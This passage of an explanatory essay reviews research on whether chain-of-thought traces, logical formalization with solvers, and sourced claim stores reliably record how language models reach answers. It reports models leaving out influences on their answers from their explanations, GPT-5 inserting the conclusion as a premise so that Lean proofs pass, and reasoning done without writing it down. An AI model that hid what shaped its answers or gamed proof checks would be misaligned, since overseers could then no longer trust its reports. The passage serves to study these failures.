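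Young compared only one run with the hint and one without, so some models may have switched answers for a reason other than the hint. In those cases, a chain of thought that didn't mention the hint could still be faithful. Zhou and colleagues reduced this problem in their study of source reports by running each model several times.

A user who sees only the final answer learns even less. In a rough keyword search, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

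Another test edits the chain of thought and checks whether the answer changes. Young reports that Lanham and colleagues cut chains short and inserted mistakes, and found that the effect on the answer varied greatly between tasks. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that text inserted into the reasoning reliably changed models' answers, but that the models often left out this influence when explaining their answers. Qwen3-235B disclosed it for only 17.9% of the most extreme insertions.

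In *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces*, Chowdhury and Manocha (2026) deleted reasoning steps one at a time for as long as the answer stayed the same. On average, they could remove 46% of the steps and keep the original answer in 86% of cases. GPT-5's solutions to grade-school problems shrank from 9.8 steps to 3.8.

The deleted steps may still have been useful, because they were deleted only after the model had written the whole chain. Suppose the model writes that R should avoid penicillins, then that amoxicillin is a penicillin, and finally that she should avoid amoxicillin. The last step is enough to preserve the answer, but the model may have needed the first two to reach it. Chowdhury and Manocha don't claim that their method reveals the model's internal computation.

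The answer therefore depends partly on the written reasoning and partly on influences that the reasoning may omit. Developers reported in 2026 that their strongest models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The J-lens can detect some of this unwritten reasoning, but someone who reads only the chain of thought will miss it.

### Text into formulas

In the logical approach, a language model translates a text into formulas, and a solver, a program with fixed rules, works out what follows from them. When the solver computes the answer, the answer depends entirely on the formulas. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) cites two early systems from 2023, Logic-LM and LINC, as evidence that this approach can work better than asking a model directly to solve multi-step logic problems.

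A solver can also check reasoning that a model has already written. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, illustrate this with a question about whether Charlie qualifies for a benefit in 2023. He was born in 2005 and lives with his parent, Bob. A document states that children under 21 who live with a parent qualify. A language model translates each step of the chain of thought and finds the premises it needs:

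| Step | Formula | Premise added | Source of premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob | birthYear(charlie) = 2005 ∧ LivesWith(charlie, bob) ∧ Parent(bob, charlie) | The same facts | Question |
| He is at most 18 in 2023 | age(charlie, 2023) ≤ 18 | Age is at most the current year minus the birth year | Common sense |
| Anyone aged 18 or under who lives with a parent qualifies | ∀x ((age(x, 2023) ≤ 18 ∧ ∃y (LivesWith(x, y) ∧ Parent(y, x))) → Qualifies(x)) | The rule for children under 21 | Document |
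| Charlie qualifies | Qualifies(charlie) | None | – |

For each step, the solver looks for a situation in which everything accepted so far is true and the step is false. If none exists, the step follows. If the step can't be true alongside what has already been accepted, the solver reports a contradiction. Otherwise, the language model looks for a supporting premise, and the system marks the step as ungrounded if it can't find an adequate one.

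The result depends on which premises the system has. If the second step were "Charlie is at most 15", the solver would find only that the step doesn't follow. Feng and colleagues write that the system would find a contradiction, but someone aged 15 or under is also at most 18, so the step is consistent with the premise about age. To find a contradiction, the solver would also need a premise about Charlie's minimum age, such as that a person's age is at least the current year minus the birth year, minus one.

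Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT on chains of thought for three sets of questions:

| Questions | Chains that passed | Right answers among those that passed | Right answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial rules and facts | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| Biomedical research | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% |
| Tax law | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% |

Passing the check was a useful sign on the artificial questions but added little on the biomedical ones. Most chains failed, and some of these may have contained sound reasoning that the system couldn't translate or support. Because the model answers before the check, its answer doesn't depend on the formulas unless it can revise it afterwards. When the model received the errors and tried again, the share of chains that passed rose by an average of 46% relative to the original rate.

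### What the solver cannot check

A solver can guarantee that a conclusion follows from the formulas, but not that the formulas have the same meaning as the text. Brunello and colleagues point out that replacing "Cube" with "P₁" throughout leaves a formula logically identical, so somebody has to specify what each symbol stands for.

The choice of symbols also limits what the solver can infer. If a model translates R's letter as HasDrugAllergy(r), the formula is true as long as the letter is, but the solver can't derive from it that she should avoid penicillin. It would need Allergic(r, penicillin), which treats the drug as a separate item.

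Some sentences have more than one correct translation. Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, give the example "Every student read a book":

∀y (Student(y) → ∃x (Book(x) ∧ Read(y, x)))

∃x (Book(x) ∧ ∀y (Student(y) → Read(y, x)))

The first formula allows each student to have read a different book, while the second requires one book that they all read. Both are valid readings, and a solver can't determine which one the writer intended.

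*Draft-and-Prune* (2026) distinguishes formulas that fail to run, which produce a visible error, from those that run but have the wrong meaning. Formulas with the wrong meaning can produce a valid proof of a false conclusion, or of the right conclusion for the wrong reason.

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) looked for such errors in formulas and proofs that GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 wrote for 303 logic problems. When the models wrote the formulas and proof together, the proof-checking program Lean accepted 87% to 99% of their output, and the researchers found no evidence that the models systematically altered the premises to make proofs succeed. But the checks could miss errors. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores, and the language model that judged the translations didn't flag the error.

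The researchers then had the models write the formulas first and prove the conclusion in a second stage, without changing the formulas. Across three runs of all the problems, GPT-5 added premises in the second stage in 107 cases. In 59 of the 105 cases the researchers analysed, the added premise was the conclusion itself. DeepSeek-R1 almost never did this, but it sometimes mistranslated a premise in the first stage.

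In one problem, a premise gave the place where somebody had won, and the conclusion was that the person had won at an event held there. The proof needed another premise linking the place to the event. DeepSeek-R1 translated the original premise as if it named the event, even though it had written in its reasoning that this would make the theorem trivial. Lean accepted the proof. GPT-5 translated the premise correctly, couldn't prove the conclusion, and added the conclusion as a premise. It then reported the answer as uncertain, so its written answer was more reliable than its proof. Comparing the formulas from the two stages reveals GPT-5's addition but not DeepSeek-R1's mistranslation, because DeepSeek-R1 used the same wrong formula in both.

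Clark and Katz check translations with a grammar of English that linguists wrote by hand. Their system uses it to derive possible readings of a sentence and converts them into formulas. If φ is the model's formula and ψ is one of these readings, the solver tests whether

¬(φ ↔ ψ)

can be true. If it can't, the two formulas are equivalent and the system accepts the translation. If the grammar can't handle a sentence or the search is incomplete, the system may decline to judge.

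They tested this on translations by three small models with up to about seven billion parameters. Only 23.1% of translations of long, deliberately difficult sentences matched the reference formula, compared with 66.1% to 73.6% on three established sets of reasoning problems. The grammar-based system agreed with the reference on at least 99.7% of translations. Language models judged translations much less accurately. When half the translations of the long sentences contained a single planted error, the best language model accepted 98.8% of the correct translations but rejected only 49.9% of the incorrect ones.

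When Clark and Katz allowed a solver to use only accepted translations, every answer it gave on the established sets was right. But it answered only 25.5%, 70.2% and 56.7% of the questions, because one rejected or unjudged premise was enough to block an answer. On the set with the 25.5% answer rate, they also let the solver use unchecked translations where there was no accepted one. This raised the share of all questions answered correctly from 25.5% to 79%, but lowered accuracy on the answered questions from 100% to 88%.

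These problems use simple, controlled English, and Clark and Katz had to adapt the system to each set's conventions. Even an accepted translation can differ from what the writer meant. The grammar allows "Some patient is not allergic" to mean that no patient is allergic, although few people would intend that. The system also doesn't match synonyms or draw medical conclusions, so it wouldn't connect R's hives with an allergy.

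### Claims with sources and rules for revision

A claim store keeps a system's claims after the conversation in which they arose. Cochinescu (2026), in *Truth for Believable AI*, a proposal from September, adds one to an unchanged language model. Each claim consists of a subject, an attribute and a value, such as France, capital and Paris. The store also records how confident the system is and whether the claim came from the model's parameters, a retrieved document, an inference or the user. The source and the confidence together determine how the system expresses the claim:

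| Source | Confidence below 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.75 | 0.75 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's parameters | Declines to answer | Very tentative | Asserts |
| Retrieved document | Very tentative | Tentative | Asserts |
| Inference | Declines to answer | Very tentative | Tentative |
| User | Very tentative | Tentative | Tentative |

The system never asserts an inference or a user's claim outright, however high its confidence. Suppose it has stored with a confidence of 0.9 that R is allergic to penicillin, and a user says she isn't. It keeps the claim unless a retrieved document, such as the skin test, supports the correction. If its confidence in the claim had been below 0.75, it would accept the correction even if the documents contradicted the user. It logs every decision and can admit a mistake only if the log contains a matching revision.

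When somebody repeats a question, the program looks in the store first and builds its reply from a template, so the answer depends on the stored claim by design. A language model given the same entry as text might ignore it when writing its own reply, as Llama sometimes ignored the passages in Yu and colleagues' experiment.

Cochinescu tested the system on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, with 120 simulated conversations about 60 countries. It passed three of the seven checks he set in advance. The full system confidently stated a falsehood in 1.8% of replies, compared with 8.7% for a version that asserted everything, but it answered fewer questions (83.3% instead of 92.5%). A version without the source labels confidently stated a falsehood only about 3% of the time, so most of the gain came from declining or hedging when confidence was low.

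The store also reduced contradictions only slightly. Versions with a store never changed an answer to a repeated question without a recorded reason. The version without one did so 2.9% of the time, but contradictions were unlikely because the model always gave the same answer to the same question. A model whose answers vary would be a better test.

When corrections contradicted a stored claim, the system was better at resisting false ones than at accepting true ones. It accepted 12 of 27 true corrections and 19 of 131 false ones. It accepted every correction about a fact it had not yet stored, including 62 false ones. The difference on stored claims depends on how complete and current the documents are, because only they can overturn a confident claim.

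The confidence scores were also weak. When the system based them on token probabilities, it tended to word correct claims less confidently than incorrect ones (an AUROC of 0.41, where 0.5 is chance). When it used the consistency of repeated answers instead, the AUROC was 0.66. With only 60 facts, both figures are compatible with chance. The log also didn't always match the conversation. In 10 of its 31 explicit admissions of error, the system withdrew a stored value that it hadn't stated earlier in that conversation.

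### How the records compare

The table compares the three kinds of record on the reliability problems they are meant to address.

| | Chain of thought | Logical translation | Claim store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the answer depend on it? | Partly | Yes, if the solver computes the answer | Yes, if a program builds the answer from the stored claims |
| Contradictions | The model may overlook them | The solver can find those that the formulas express | A program can find conflicting values for the same attribute |
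| Sources | The model may leave out what influenced it | Only if the system labels each premise | Each claim has a label |
| Assumptions | A later step may treat one as a fact | A conditional formula keeps it separate | The store needs links from each conclusion to its assumptions |
| Confidence | The stated confidence may be badly calibrated | A proof gives no probability that its premises are true | The score is only as good as the signal behind it |
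| Main remaining error | Unwritten influences | Wrong or missing formulas | Wrong entries and missing links |

In R's file, these errors could hide the contradiction between the letter and the skin test. A solver will find it if it has the right formulas for both. A claim store will find it if it records the two as values of the same attribute. But if it files the hives under "reactions" and the skin test under "test results", it will keep both without detecting a conflict.

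Cochinescu's source labels also don't record which claims an inference came from. If the doctor withdraws the claim about the allergy, the label "inference" on the treatment plan doesn't show that the plan relied on that claim. A truth maintenance system records these dependencies, and a claim store could do the same. VeriCoT already records the premises behind each step, though it would need to recheck the later steps whenever somebody withdrew a premise.

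Developers can test whether an answer depends on one of these records much more easily than whether it depends on an activation. They can change R's allergy in the record from penicillin to aspirin, leave everything else the same, and run the system again. If the new plan still avoids penicillin, the system is relying on something outside the record, perhaps the original letter. If the plan avoids aspirin, it depends on the entry, but someone still has to compare the entry with the letter to check that the model copied it correctly.
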